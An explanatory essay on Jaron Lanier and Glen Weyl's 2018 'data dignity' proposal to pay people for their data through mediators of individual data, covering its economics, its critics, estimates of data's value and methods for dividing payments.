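# Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl's "A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society" (2018)

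## What the essay proposed

*A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* is an essay by Jaron Lanier and E. Glen Weyl that Harvard Business Review published on September 26, 2018. Lanier and Weyl want internet companies to pay people for the data they produce, and people to pay for online services that are now free. A new kind of body, the mediator of individual data (MID), would bargain over the data. It would be larger than a person and smaller than a state. Lanier and Weyl use the term "data dignity" for an economy that recognizes and pays people for their data and gives them a say in its use.

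Lanier and Weyl both worked at Microsoft in 2018. Lanier is a computer scientist and composer who helped start the virtual reality industry in the 1980s. Weyl, an economist in the company's research arm, published *Radical Markets* that year with Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago.

Lanier and Weyl attack the familiar bargain in which a search engine or social network charges its users nothing, records what they do, and sells advertisers the chance to reach the people most likely to buy. In the essay's opening lines, they call this "targeted advertising derived from data surveillance" and describe a growing view that it is unsustainable and undesirable. The economics blog Digitopoly explained in *Paying for Data* (2019) that a platform uses these records both to aim advertisements at the person who left them and to improve the algorithms that aim advertisements at everybody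 else.

Lanier also complains that platforms have a reason to stir up outrage, because it reliably holds people's attention and attention brings in advertising money. A critical article on The Good Men Project, republished from the online publication OneZero, reports that he often holds up Netflix as the alternative, because viewers who paid for a subscription got better television. The example supports only half of the plan, since Netflix shows that people will pay for a service they value but does not pay its viewers for anything.

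### From siren servers to data labor

Lanier had already set out the core of the idea in his book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). The book criticized "siren servers", firms that lure people with free services and collect their data at almost no cost. One of his examples was Google's translation software, which draws on translations that people have put online, while those translators receive nothing. Lanier proposed two-way links that would keep every piece of information connected to its source, so that small automatic payments could flow back to whoever made it. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that across the economy a few companies and individuals grow very rich while jobs, the middle classes and what he called "economic dignity" disappear.

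The economics followed in a five-page paper of 2018. Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, asked why a market for something so useful pays its suppliers no money. Lanier and Weyl were two of the five authors. They began with a matter of classification. Companies treat data as capital, a kind of exhaust from people's consumption that belongs to whoever collects it. The five authors propose to treat data as labor, that is, as work done by users. They think the choice affects a good deal more than vocabulary:

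| Issue | Data as capital | Data as labor |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the data | The company | The individual |
| Whose effort the rewards encourage | Entrepreneurs | Ordinary contributors |
| How people live as AI spreads | A universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) | Paid data work |
| Where people find self-esteem | Outside work | In "digital dignity" |
| Terms between users and platforms | Free services for free data | A labor market, with institutions strong enough to check the platforms |

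Lanier and Weyl concede that the contrast is too stark. Users do not produce data alone, since a firm has to track, record and organize what people do. Computing power, programmers and entrepreneurs also add value. They claim that in a competitive market the users' share of that value would be more than negligible.

How fast extra data lose their value matters a great deal. In ordinary statistics they lose it quickly, since the ten-thousandth answer to a survey hardly changes the average. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues conjecture that machine learning takes on harder tasks as the data grow, and that these tasks may be worth disproportionately more, so the returns may fall only slowly or even rise. They point out that this fits the dominance of a few large firms, but that other explanations would too, such as people choosing a network because all their friends already use it.

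They attribute the missing pay to monopsony, a market with one buyer, or very few, who can hold the price down. *Should we treat data as labor?*, the paper's plain-language companion piece for the Brookings Institution, explains monopsony as the reverse of monopoly, in which a seller keeps the price high and sells less. A monopsonist keeps the price low and buys less.

The buyers also benefited from the internet's history. Early internet companies spent investors' money to attract users, with little idea of a business model, and the free software movement led people to expect free services. When Google and then Facebook turned to targeted advertising, users got used to giving up data in return for those services. Posner, in *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor*, compares the result to a softball game in a park. Nobody thinks the picnickers should pay the players, although professionals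 earn wages for playing, and a player who asked for money would seem rude. He finds a closer parallel in housework, which married women long did unpaid because custom did not count it as work the way it counted a man's job.

The paper has some evidence for monopsony from the elasticity of labor supply, which is the percentage by which the amount of work offered rises when pay rises by one percent. In the textbook model, a single buyer facing an elasticity of *e* maximizes profit by paying workers *e*/(1 + *e*) of what their work adds to revenue, which is half at an elasticity of 1 and a fifth at 0.25. Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri had randomly varied wages on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and found elasticities well below 1. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues estimated even lower elasticities for a Microsoft program that rewards people with loyalty points for searching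 on Bing.

Both estimates came from work in progress. If people barely respond to pay, a large buyer can pay them very little, but higher pay would also bring in few extra searches. The claim that unpaid data hold back the economy therefore has to rest mainly on the quality of the data.

Lanier and Weyl argue that paying for data would improve its quality. The people best placed to supply useful data are often those who know a task from the inside, and they have no reason to make the effort unpaid. Companies that hold records of skilled work will not give them to AI developers for free either. Developers instead pay strangers with little context to label examples, or coax corrections out of people using a free service, as the language app Duolingo does. Posner thinks that the big companies would get better data if they paid for specific contributions, and that they hold back to avoid disturbing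 a habit that suits them. None of the three estimates how much better the data would be.

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues also worry about who receives the income. They note that firms like Facebook, Google and Microsoft match or exceed Walmart in market value but employ between a tenth and a hundredth as many people. They roughly estimate that wages take a far smaller share of these firms' income than the traditional 60 to 70 percent. If more of the economy becomes like this, most of its income will go to the owners of capital.

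### Countervailing power

The paper's remedy is "countervailing power", a phrase the economist John Kenneth Galbraith used in 1952 for large institutions that offset a concentrated buyer. Competition could supply some of that power. Companies that trail Facebook and Google in collecting data might pay users to catch up, and the paper names Microsoft as a firm that could gain if people saw themselves as producers. Two of the authors worked at Microsoft, and the paper thanks the company's leaders for their encouragement.

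Governments could also help. European data protection law already lets people withdraw their data or move them to a competitor. But existing labor law is poorly suited to work that people do while they shop or chat, and in the Brookings piece the authors ask how a "minimum data wage" would work. The last element is a data labor union. The authors expected the plan to succeed only through a combination of competition, regulation and organized users.

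Posner and Weyl described the union most fully in the fifth chapter of *Radical Markets*. They wrote that users are paid nothing for their data beyond the services they get in exchange. A user who wants more has no leverage, because Facebook would not notice the loss of one account. A union with enough members could threaten a strike. In the simplest version, it asks everyone to stay off the site for a day. In a more elaborate one, members reach their Facebook accounts through the union's platform, and the union can block or limit access until the company agrees to pay.

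Lanier and Weyl argue that such a strike would hurt more than a factory strike because the strikers are also the customers, so Facebook would lose data and advertising revenue on the same day. Friends would help enforce it, since nobody likes to be seen breaking a strike that everyone else has joined. Between strikes, the union would certify the quality of its members' data and help them develop their skills, as industrial unions once did.

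Posner and Weyl admitted that the technical details would be complex and that a data union might abuse its authority. That danger is clear in the gateway version, where the union could lock members out of their own accounts. Posner and Weyl judged that the gains would outweigh the losses because no market for data labor yet existed.

### How the design works

A MID does much the same job as this union. *Community by Design* (2025), a later paper on social media, lists MIDs alongside data unions, data trusts and data cooperatives as names for organizations through which people bargain collectively over data. It defines data dignity broadly, to include general recognition and decent working conditions as well as fair pay.

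According to the Good Men Project's account of the essay, people would pay to use Facebook, and Facebook would pay them for their data, giving them a modest but continuous income. They would also pay for any other service that relies on other people's data. They would therefore gain money overall only if they earned more from their data than they spent on these services.

A MID would bargain collectively for its members, including over royalties or wages, and help set industry standards. A wage pays once for producing data, while a royalty pays each time someone uses the data, so royalties require a record of use.

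There are practical reasons to leave this to an organization. An individual lacks leverage and would have to handle many tiny transactions with dozens of companies, each of which knows far more than she does about what her data are worth. One person's data can also often substitute for another's, so a company that dislikes her price can buy from someone else.

Lanier and Weyl say that a MID must not allow the permanent sale of a person's data. It can license the data only for a limited time. The Good Men Project's article does not give the essay's reasons for this rule, but a company that had bought the data outright would never have to negotiate for them again, and each such sale would weaken the remaining members. The article also mentions wider conditions, including better regulation of content and privacy and a decentralized digital infrastructure.

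Lanier expanded on the proposal in a 2019 series for the New York Times. According to Xische's *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity* (2019), he described MIDs as larger than an individual and smaller than a nation, much like unions. Some would pay members immediately and others in a lump sum at year's end. People who preferred a free service to payment could keep it, as long as they could see what data the company had collected and how it was used. Sloane's *Our Industry Should Consider Becoming Advocates for Data Dignity* (2019) reports that Lanier told viewers they should have a permanent moral claim to any data that would not exist without them.

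### One member's year

Suppose Marta, a bus driver who speaks Spanish and English, corrects machine translations online some evenings and posts family photographs on a social network. She joins a mediator of individual data (MID) for bilingual people.

Accounts of the plan differ on what MIDs would be. The Good Men Project describes them as groups of volunteers. Digitopoly describes it as unclear whether they would emerge on their own, and so might be just another set of technology companies, or whether regulators would have to create them. Marta therefore cannot know in advance who would run her MID or which authority, if any, would supervise it.

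She authorizes the MID to license her data. To bargain, it must be able to withhold the data, and the only mechanism proposed for this is the gateway that Posner and Weyl sketched for their union. Lanier and Weyl don't explain how the MID would recover the years of corrections and photographs that companies already hold.

The MID now approaches a translation company on behalf of 200,000 members, and the company agrees to pay $60 million for a one-year license. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Lanier and Weyl expect such a bargain to produce a price, but it is unclear how the two sides would arrive at $60 million rather than $6 million. Digitopoly compares the problem to music royalties, where economists still regularly fight over the right price even though property rights are clear and collecting agencies and regulators have long been in place.

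Next the MID has to divide the money. An equal split gives every member $300. A split by contribution might give Marta $900 for thousands of careful corrections and nothing to a member who made none, but somebody would have to measure what each person added. In *Data As Labor*, a sympathetic essay on later plans for data cooperatives, Gardels treats the method of distribution as unsettled and asks whether the money should go into a common fund that pays everyone a dividend. He also asks who controls overlapping data. For example, Marta's photographs show her cousin, who may belong to another MID or to none, and the design has no stated rule for such photographs.

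Marta receives the payment at once or at the end of the year, depending on the MID, and uses it to pay for the services she uses. If she took the equal split and her social network costs $10 a month, she is $180 ahead before the MID takes out its own costs. The accounts of the proposal do not give the amount of those costs or explain how she could check the company's books or the MID's.

### The promised sums

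Lanier and Weyl estimate how much people could earn under their plan. In a passage that the Good Men Project quotes, they write that existing attempts to value data suggest many Americans could earn $500 to $1,000 a year. They consider this too low because most of the value of data never appears in any accounts. They estimate that a family of four could receive up to $20,000 a year, or $5,000 a person, which is five to ten times the existing estimates. Whether any of these sums is plausible depends on how one values data. It is unclear from the article whether the $20,000 is before or after the family pays for the services it uses.

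### Property or labor

Accounts of the plan differ on what kind of right it would create. Digitopoly interprets it as a scheme to give consumers property rights and a cheaper way to defend them, and the Good Men Project also writes of turning data into property. The *data dignity* entry in TechTarget's online technology glossary treats data as a form of property but also lists "data as labor" as another name for data dignity.

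The confusion has some basis in the authors' own work. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues argue throughout for treating data as labor, yet they describe data as "user possessions" and name the individual as the owner. Phenomenal World (2020), a publication on political economy, groups formal property rights and labor rights in data together as "propertarian" reforms.

Lanier and Weyl want to ban the permanent sale of data, which would treat data like labor rather than ordinary property. The owner of a house can normally sell it for good, while a worker can hire out her time for a month or a year but cannot sell herself. Critics of property in data doubt that the ban would survive once people thought of their data as something they own.

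## Whether payment protects people or legitimises surveillance

The essay's critics mostly agree that technology companies hold too much power over people's data, but they doubt that payment would reduce that power, and some expect it to make the problem worse. Joshua Adams, whom Moguldom describes as a journalist and communication academic, interviewed several of them for the critical article on The Good Men Project.

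### Property and the power to refuse

Christopher Sprigman, a law professor at New York University who studies intellectual property, expects users to get "crumbs" for their data and companies to get "the rhetoric of property" in return. When people object to how a company uses their data, the company now has to defend taking it, but once it has paid, it can say that it bought the data. Botero Arcila (2020), in *The system is rigged against users*, expects companies to answer complaints with "but I paid for it".

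*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) describes a case in which buying data made surveillance harder to challenge. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought access to a database of phone locations, drawn from games and weather apps, and used it to find and arrest people it suspected of being undocumented. Under a 2018 Supreme Court decision, ICE might have needed a warrant to get these records directly from phone carriers or app companies. A constitutional challenge is weaker because ICE bought them as any other customer could. The phone owners received nothing, so a legal market in data can have this effect even when the people concerned aren't paid. Paying them would probably make the original collection of the data harder to challenge too.

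Adams gives examples of how a company could weaken the ban on permanent sale. Facebook could offer a free subscription in exchange for an exclusive long-term license, or write into its terms that it gets the first bid if a user sells. A long exclusive license that renewed automatically would differ little from a sale.

The proposal can be defended on the grounds that labor is not property, and that labor law sets limits neither side can sign away. Viljoen, a legal scholar, thinks the label matters less, because lawyers can easily turn labor into capital. Partners in a limited liability partnership, for example, contribute their work but take their income as owners, which lowers their taxes. Workers' protection comes from the legal limits, and hardly any exist for data work. Sarah Clarke, a privacy consultant, considers "data employment" a possible alternative to selling data, but she warns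 that it could bring discrimination and unfair pay, and that no laws are ready to deal with either.

Clarke also rejects data ownership itself, arguing that information about a person cannot be separated from that person and become someone else's property. In the European Union, she says, people give others temporary custody of their data, not ownership. Lanier and Weyl's time-limited license is fairly similar, so her objection counts more against outright property schemes than against theirs. It applies more strongly to their scheme if the license does not really end, for example because a company keeps using a model it trained on the data.

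Sprigman also objects to the transaction costs, which are the costs of making and enforcing deals. Somebody would have to write the contracts, run the payment system, handle termination fees and regulate it all. A MID would reduce these costs by negotiating once for thousands of people. Viljoen, who also criticises payment schemes, warns critics not to rely too much on the argument that they are impractical, since advertising exchanges already price billions of views almost instantly. Sprigman would accept the costs if the plan protected privacy or increased competition, but he expects it to do neither.

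### Paying people to keep the cameras

Ulises Mejias, a media scholar at the State University of New York, argues that proposals like Lanier's would leave surveillance in place. Companies "would just be paying us to put up with" it, he said in an interview for Malwarebytes' *‘Data as property’ promises fix for privacy problems, but could deepen inequality* (2019). He asks people to imagine discovering that a company's cameras record every moment of their lives, including the most intimate. The company refuses to remove the cameras but offers to pay for the recordings. Mejias calls this the opposite of dignity, because the company offers money instead of ending the injustice.

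Mejias and Nick Couldry, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, think that tracking does harm that money cannot repair. In *Colonized by Data*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) use the term "data colonialism" for an order in which companies appropriate human life so that they can continuously extract data from it for profit. They compare this to the way colonizers took land and justified it by declaring that the land belonged to nobody, though they do not claim that it matches the violence of historical colonialism. Lanier and Weyl similarly complain that companies treat data as free land. But they want companies to pay for the data, while Couldry and Mejias question whether companies should be extracting it at all.

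Their reason is that a person, to be free, must be able to think about her life, her work or her death without interference from any outside system. They call this "the minimal integrity of the self" and believe that unlimited tracking erodes it. They accept some data collection, and welcome an app that shows where the bus is as long as it gathers nothing else about its user. But they would stop some practices whatever the benefits, such as tracking warehouse workers so closely that no movement goes unobserved.

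Lanier and Weyl have two answers to the objection that payment legitimises surveillance. The first is that the household with the cameras has little bargaining power because it negotiates alone, whereas a mediator of individual data (MID) would negotiate for many people and could refuse a use of their data as well as set a price for it. The second is that if people paid for social networks, the companies would depend less on advertising and have less reason to track their users.

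Paying people for their data works against refusal, because it gives them a reason to produce more. Wendy Grossman predicts in net.wars' *I never paid for it in my life* that people paid to post on Facebook would upload indiscriminately. A MID funded by a share of the license fees would have a similar reason to agree to licenses. Primavera De Filippi, who responded to Couldry and Mejias at their talk, added that a company that pays its users still accumulates their data and trains AI on them. She would rather make such companies give others access to what they have built. The power to refuse therefore answers Mejias only if MIDs would use it.

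### Who would sell first

Mejias also expects payment to deepen inequality, because richer people could afford privacy while poorer people would have to accept more intrusion. Adams compares an assistant professor in Boston with a factory worker in Mumbai who is a Dalit, a member of the castes long treated as untouchable. The professor's data would probably be worth more, so she could join a stronger MID and hold out for better terms, while the worker might need the money at once. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Malwarebytes that parents who struggle to feed their children would agree to sell their data before hearing the price.

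According to net.wars, Google has already paid homeless people in Atlanta to let it scan their faces, to make a training dataset more diverse. The digital rights group EFF objects to AT&T phone plans that would take $5 to $10 off the bills of customers who agree to more targeted advertising. It also points out that the price of data can be far too low to reflect the harm they cause. Companies sell lists of 1,000 people with conditions such as depression or anorexia for $79, or about eight cents a person.

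A defender of payment can reply that poor people do not have this privacy now, because companies already take their data for free. Poverty also pushes people into bad jobs, and the usual response is a minimum wage or a union rather than a ban on paid work. A MID that negotiated one price for all its members would stop the neediest from undercutting the rest. But the comparison with labor also shows that such remedies can be slow. The Economist, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *What if People Were Paid For Their Data?*, says wages took decades to reach livable levels after people became free to sell their labor.

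EFF would instead protect everyone by law, requiring companies to ask for consent before they use people's information and to process only what a service needs, and allowing individuals to sue companies that break the rules. Such laws could coexist with MIDs, and Lanier and Weyl also call for better privacy regulation. But if payment came before the law prohibited the worst uses, poor members would be selling protection that richer people kept. With those prohibitions already in place, they could sell only what the law allowed anyone to sell.

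### Traces and work

Grossman also questions whether most data come from anything like work. Lanier's examples are deliberate acts, such as writing posts or tagging photographs. But companies also trade in traces that people leave without thinking, such as browsing histories, payment records and mouse movements. Grossman cites Will Rinehart's distinction between data that people volunteer, data that companies observe and data that companies infer from the other two. She thinks Facebook and Google earn their money from the inferences.

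This affects consent as well as pay. People can revise or delete their posts, but they don't know what their mouse movements reveal. Even deliberate sharing can have results that no seller could foresee. Parents who posted photographs of their children on Flickr did not expect that in 2014 its owner, Yahoo, would offer researchers a collection of users' photographs for training AI.

In the everyday sense of the word, the objection is right. Marta, the bus driver in the earlier example, could reasonably call her evenings of correcting translations work, but she would hardly say the same of scrolling past her cousin's photographs while the network timed how long she looked at each. Lanier and Weyl's argument about quality is also weaker for scrolling. Payment might persuade Marta to correct translations more carefully, but it cannot make her scroll more skillfully, and it might tempt her to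 scroll for the money.

A better defense does not depend on effort. Labor law exists largely because a worker usually needs a job more than the employer needs that worker, and because employers can keep deciding what the job involves. Users are in a similar position. A platform loses little when one of them leaves, and its terms often let it reuse old data for new purposes. Breaking up the largest companies would not entirely solve this, since a smaller platform would also lose little when one user left. This is a good argument for collective bargaining, including strikes, whether or not scrolling is work, but it does not show that every trace users leave deserves a wage. A strike would also need legal support, since a company that can keep the strikers' old data, or the models it trained on that data, loses less when they leave.

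### People outside the deal

Viljoen's main argument concerns people who are not part of the transaction. She distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relations between that person and everyone who resembles them in some relevant way. Payment schemes change only the vertical relation.

In Viljoen's example, Adam's tattoo images go to a company called TattooView AI. The data help to identify people with similar tattoos as suspected gang members, and the authorities detain Ben as a result. Paying Adam does not help Ben, who has the same interest as Adam in the use of such images but no part in the deal. Giving Adam a strong right to refuse does not help Ben either, because the company can learn the same pattern from other people's images. Viljoen's argument therefore also counts against privacy laws that rely on each person's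 consent.

Economists would call Ben's detention an externality, a harm to someone outside a transaction. Viljoen accepts the description but thinks it is incomplete. A factory owner would gladly produce without pollution, whereas a data company would want to keep the links between people that make its data valuable.

The harm also falls unevenly. Viljoen imagines that Alice installs a video doorbell connected to a neighborhood alert service, which works with the police. The doorbell films her neighbors Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, without their consent, but Cara faces a greater risk of violence from the police or other neighbors. Paying all three equally would not change that difference in risk.

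Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide which data to collect and for what purpose. She compares two bodies that record every household's water use. Watercorp, a company, can sell the information to insurers and advertisers or use it to raise prices at peak hours. Waterorg, a public authority in a dry region, uses it to share water fairly during droughts. If households could opt out of Waterorg's records, the poorest and driest districts might suffer most from bad planning. Viljoen would let Waterorg make collection compulsory if the people affected have a real say in its purposes.

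Viljoen's remedy may not work against ICE, one of her own examples, because ICE is an agency of an elected government and a majority may approve of what it does with location data. She asks for constitutional limits and special concern for minorities, and much depends on how strong these are. Her criticism of individual payment does not depend on her remedy, and it also applies to MIDs, because a MID bargains for its members and Ben may not be one.

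### Data coalitions

Matt Prewitt, the president of the RadicalxChange Foundation, accepts much of this criticism. In *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, he writes that data "cannot be owned, but must be governed", and compares individual ownership to thousands of people owning different threads of one blanket. RadicalxChange lists Viljoen's article as further reading on data dignity. The foundation still wants people to negotiate compensation, but as part of joint decisions about how companies use their data.

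Writing as if from 2022, Prewitt describes an imaginary 2021 law that created "data coalitions". Large companies must negotiate with a coalition before they use data about its members. Members vote on its decisions, directly or through delegates, and can leave for another coalition. Some coalitions concentrate on privacy, others on research or income. If a coalition and the messaging service Slack cannot agree on terms, the coalition's members cannot use Slack. The coalitions' authority extends to data people generate passively, even a store sensor's record that an unidentified person walked past.

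He thinks that such bodies could not grow without three legal changes:

- Companies must be unable to go around the coalitions and buy from whoever will sell most cheaply.
- Regulation must keep coalitions independent of businesses that exploit data, and help to settle disputes when their members' data overlap.
- People must be able to delegate their existing legal rights over data to a coalition for a time.

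This version answers the passive-data objection, since people can vote on how a store may use its sensors without having done any work. It also largely answers Clarke, and it gives the companies Sprigman describes less basis for talking about property. But if a coalition is formed to earn money, a buyer could still say that it had paid.

Coalitions would only partly answer the objection about poverty. Companies could no longer target the neediest individuals, but people who need money might still choose the coalitions that sell the most data. Couldry and Mejias would also want some tracking to stop for everyone, and a privacy coalition can refuse tracking only for its members.

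Viljoen's problem is the hardest. If a coalition that wants income licenses its members' tattoo images, the resulting system can still identify members of a privacy coalition and people who joined none. Prewitt recognizes the overlap but leaves the rules for resolving it to future regulators. A solution would have to let one coalition restrict what another may sell, or let a public body decide for both. Coalitions would then contend over rules that bind all of them, rather than each bargaining only for its own members.

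### Who would control a MID

Marlow thinks the winners from payment would be the "data agents" who arrange the sales. An agent could take a cut each time the data changed hands, and if it got a nickel for every cent the user got, its earnings would add up over hundreds of thousands of sales. One such agent, Hu-manity.co, which offered an app for managing and leasing medical data, was among the strongest supporters of a 2019 Oregon bill to let people sell that data. Marlow objected that the bill guaranteed patients no particular share of the profits. Another data agent, Health Wizz, told legislators that they did not need more privacy legislation.

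Prewitt's coalitions have more safeguards than the MIDs of the original essay. They owe their members fiduciary duties, or legal obligations to act in the members' interest, and members can vote or leave. Each safeguard has limits. In a coalition of millions, one member has about as little influence on a vote as on a platform, and if she leaves, she may lose access to services she uses every day.

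She would also find it hard to judge whether her coalition had made a good deal. Couldry compares selling data to being blindfolded in a market, because the means of valuing the data are inside systems that users cannot inspect. A MID could employ experts, but they would need access to the company's records, and Prewitt's three legal changes do not include a right to that access. Members would also need a right to inspect the MID's accounts.

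Fiduciary duties would not help Ben. They could make his position worse, since a MID with a strict duty to its members might have to accept a profitable deal that harmed only outsiders like him.

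## How much data is worth and whether contributions can be measured

Lanier and Weyl's figure of $20,000 for a family of four, or $5,000 a person, would total $1.7 trillion a year for about 340 million Americans. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook, had combined worldwide revenue of about $515 billion in 2024. That revenue is less than a third of the total, and the companies also had to pay for staff and data centers from it.

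How Lanier and Weyl arrived at the figure is unclear. The Good Men Project quotes it without a calculation. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues do not give one either, writing only that data labor could become "a significant fraction of national income" and citing projections that AI might automate as many as half of all jobs in the coming decades. The $1.7 trillion would be 5 to 6 percent of a roughly $30 trillion US economy. It is therefore easier to defend as a forecast for a heavily automated economy than as an estimate of what people could have earned in 2018.

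### Early estimates

Will Rinehart checked the figure in 2019 on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog that opposes government intervention online. People then spent about 456 hours a year on social media, so $5,000 would pay them about $11 an hour. Facebook's revenue per user in the United States and Canada was about $112 in 2018, or about 2% of $5,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lanier and Weyl because their plan covers data from many companies, not just Facebook.

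Rinehart also showed how much estimates of data's value depend on the method. When Microsoft bought LinkedIn, it reportedly paid $260 for each monthly active user. Market prices for data are usually far lower. Some state motor vehicle departments sold records for as little as a cent each, and the College Board sold high school students' names and approximate test scores for 47 cents a name. A Dutch student who auctioned all his personal data, however, got €350.

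Another method is to value users' time at the average wage. At $28 an hour, 20 hours a month on Facebook comes to about $6,700 a year. This exceeds even Lanier and Weyl's estimate, but it measures what the site is worth to its users rather than what their data are worth to the site.

Market prices are low partly because data can be valuable to the company that collected them and nearly worthless to anyone else. When the casino company Caesars Entertainment went through bankruptcy, its customer loyalty program was its most valuable asset, at nearly $1 billion. But according to an official report, the program would probably be hard to sell, because other casinos could not easily merge it with their own. A MID could face the same problem if only one company had much use for its members' data.

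### Value off the books

Economists have since tried to measure the value Lanier and Weyl believe is missing from the accounts. Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, include the services people receive in exchange for data instead of money. They infer how much data firms have from how accurately the firms forecast their revenue, and put the total value at about 1.5 percent of GDP.

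In a $30 trillion economy, this would be $450 billion, or about $1,300 a person. That is more than the $500 to $1,000 that Lanier and Weyl considered too low, but only about a quarter of their own estimate. People could not expect to receive all of it, since firms also contribute to the value and users already get part of it as free services. But a method based on revenue forecasts may miss much of what data are worth for training AI models.

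Prices for AI training data have so far been modest. Quartz (2026) reports that Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its content, which would be a dollar each if divided among 60 million people. Quartz also cites an estimate of $3.59 billion for the global market for AI training datasets in 2025. If Americans received all of it, they would get about $11 each.

These prices are consistent with Lanier and Weyl's argument that data are cheap because the people who produce them cannot bargain. But how much more a buyer would pay depends on how much it would lose without the data.

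### Why one person's data are cheap

In a Digitopoly post on the plan, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that paying people for their data would clearly help them when a platform uses it to choose the ads they see. A coat shop that has to pay a customer for her data may recover the money by charging her more for the coat.

Gans draws on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar to discuss algorithms that predict what other people will buy. In his paraphrase, a good algorithm needs patterns that hold for many people, so one person's data can replace another's. The price of each person's data is therefore low, and may be too low. Gans sees this as one reason Lanier wants people to negotiate together.

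Suppose Ana's data alone are worth $9 to a firm, and so are Tom's, but because their data are similar, both together are worth only $10. If Ana refuses to sell, the firm can still buy Tom's data, so it loses only $1. She therefore cannot get more than $1 by holding out, and neither can Tom, so together they receive at most $2 for data worth $10.

If one MID represents both Ana and Tom, it can withhold the full $10 of value, and an even split with the firm would give them $2.50 each. If they join rival MIDs, each MID can again withhold only $1. Having ten million members would not help a MID if its rival had ten million similar members.

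A MID must therefore represent most of the people whose data could replace its members' data, or else coordinate with its rivals. According to RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), US antitrust law forbids creators to organize like this, or at least makes them too nervous to try. Organizing this way also conflicts with the safeguards in Prewitt's plan. Members are better protected from a bad coalition if they can move to another, but the more coalitions offer similar data, the less each can demand.

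The problem would be smaller if data became more valuable in combination. If Ana's and Tom's data were worth $2 each separately and $10 together, withholding either person's data would reduce the total value by $8. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues' conjecture that returns to data might rise is therefore very important for pay, but it would have to hold for ordinary users' data, not only for rare expert work.

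Even a strong MID would have to agree on a price. Gans draws a comparison with music royalties, based on a dispute he took part in where even the structure of the price was hard to settle. He answers promises of $20,000 for households with the Australian phrase "tell 'em they're dreaming", and adds that people can write music and not earn that much.

### How to divide the money

Researchers often propose dividing the money by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. If contributors arrive one at a time, each person's Shapley value is the amount they add on arrival, averaged over every possible order. In the example, whoever arrives first adds $9 and whoever arrives second adds $1, so Ana and Tom each have a Shapley value of $5, and the two shares add up to the full $10.

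The simpler leave-one-out method measures how much the firm would lose if one person's data disappeared. It gives Ana and Tom $1 each and leaves $8 unassigned. Both calculations are correct. The leave-one-out figure is close to what Ana or Tom could get by bargaining alone. The Shapley value is one idea of a fair division, which no firm is obliged to pay.

The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose two MIDs each have all the data a firm needs, and that data is worth $10 to the firm. Each MID has a Shapley value of $5. If one splits into two on paper, and each half still has enough data, the three bodies get $3.33 each, so the MID that split now receives $6.67 without adding any data. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this a "shell company attack" and proposes a formula that rewards a group for its members' contributions, however the data are grouped.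 Although splitting raises a MID's payment under the ordinary formula, it would weaken the MID's position in a real negotiation.

Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated how such payments would affect inequality. They used ten datasets, including medical records, credit applications and product reviews. For each record, they estimated how much a model's error would change without it, and used that estimate to calculate the record's share of the money.

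Some records make a model worse, so the researchers tried four rules for treating them. They compared payments between men and women, between people under and over 40, and between racial groups. The table shows the average gap between groups.

| Payment rule | Lower group's median payment as a share of the higher group's |
|---|---|
| Raise all scores equally until the lowest is zero | 100% |
| Pay records with above-median scores twice as much as the rest | 70% |
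| Pay for the size of the effect, whether helpful or harmful | 56% |
| Pay nothing for harmful records | 24% |

The third rule has a sensible purpose, since a model may misread a handwritten 7 with a bar across it, but the example can also alert developers to a style of writing they had overlooked. Yet when applied to one income dataset, the rule gave the median man two and a half times as much as the median woman.

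Vincent and colleagues measured overall inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone receives the same and 100 if one person receives everything. The two rules at the bottom of the table produced values around 80 in some cases, compared with 39.1 for US incomes. Payments for Yelp and Amazon reviews were very unequal even under the first rule, because some people write far more reviews than others.

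When the researchers instead added up the good and bad effects of each person's reviews before applying the first rule, the index never rose above 1.6. Everyone then received almost the same amount, which makes the expense of measuring each contribution hard to justify. A MID would therefore have to choose how equal to make the payments rather than leave that to the formula.

The estimates were also less reliable for more complex models. The researchers checked them by retraining the models without selected records. The correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.93 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, but only 0.24 for a neural network that classified images.

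### Tracing contributors to AI models

Chatbots and image generators make contributions harder to measure, because each output may draw on the work of a huge number of people. In *There Is No A.I.* (The New Yorker, 2023), Lanier describes such systems as a form of collaboration between the people who supplied the data. He proposes tracing "the most unique and influential contributors" to a valuable output.

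Lanier gives the example of someone asking a model for an animated film of their children in an oil-painting world of talking cats. A system might calculate that certain oil painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers had been essential to the film, and they would receive credit and perhaps money. The system would not have to account for the billions of people whose writing helped the model learn grammar, though mediators of individual data (MIDs) might bring more people in over time.

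Lanier doubts that data dignity could ever "grow enough to sustain all of society", but hopes for at least "a new creative class". This is a narrower promise than $20,000 for a family of four. He also wants to trace sources for reasons other than pay. For instance, if a chatbot is manipulative, its developers could find the fan fiction or soap opera it learned this from and adjust the training data.

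Lanier has continued to make this argument. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026), he compared credit for AI training data to citations in science, which keep later work connected to the people it builds on. Boran's *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (2026) reports that Lanier also compared a language model to a version of Wikipedia whose contributors are less visible and took part less willingly.

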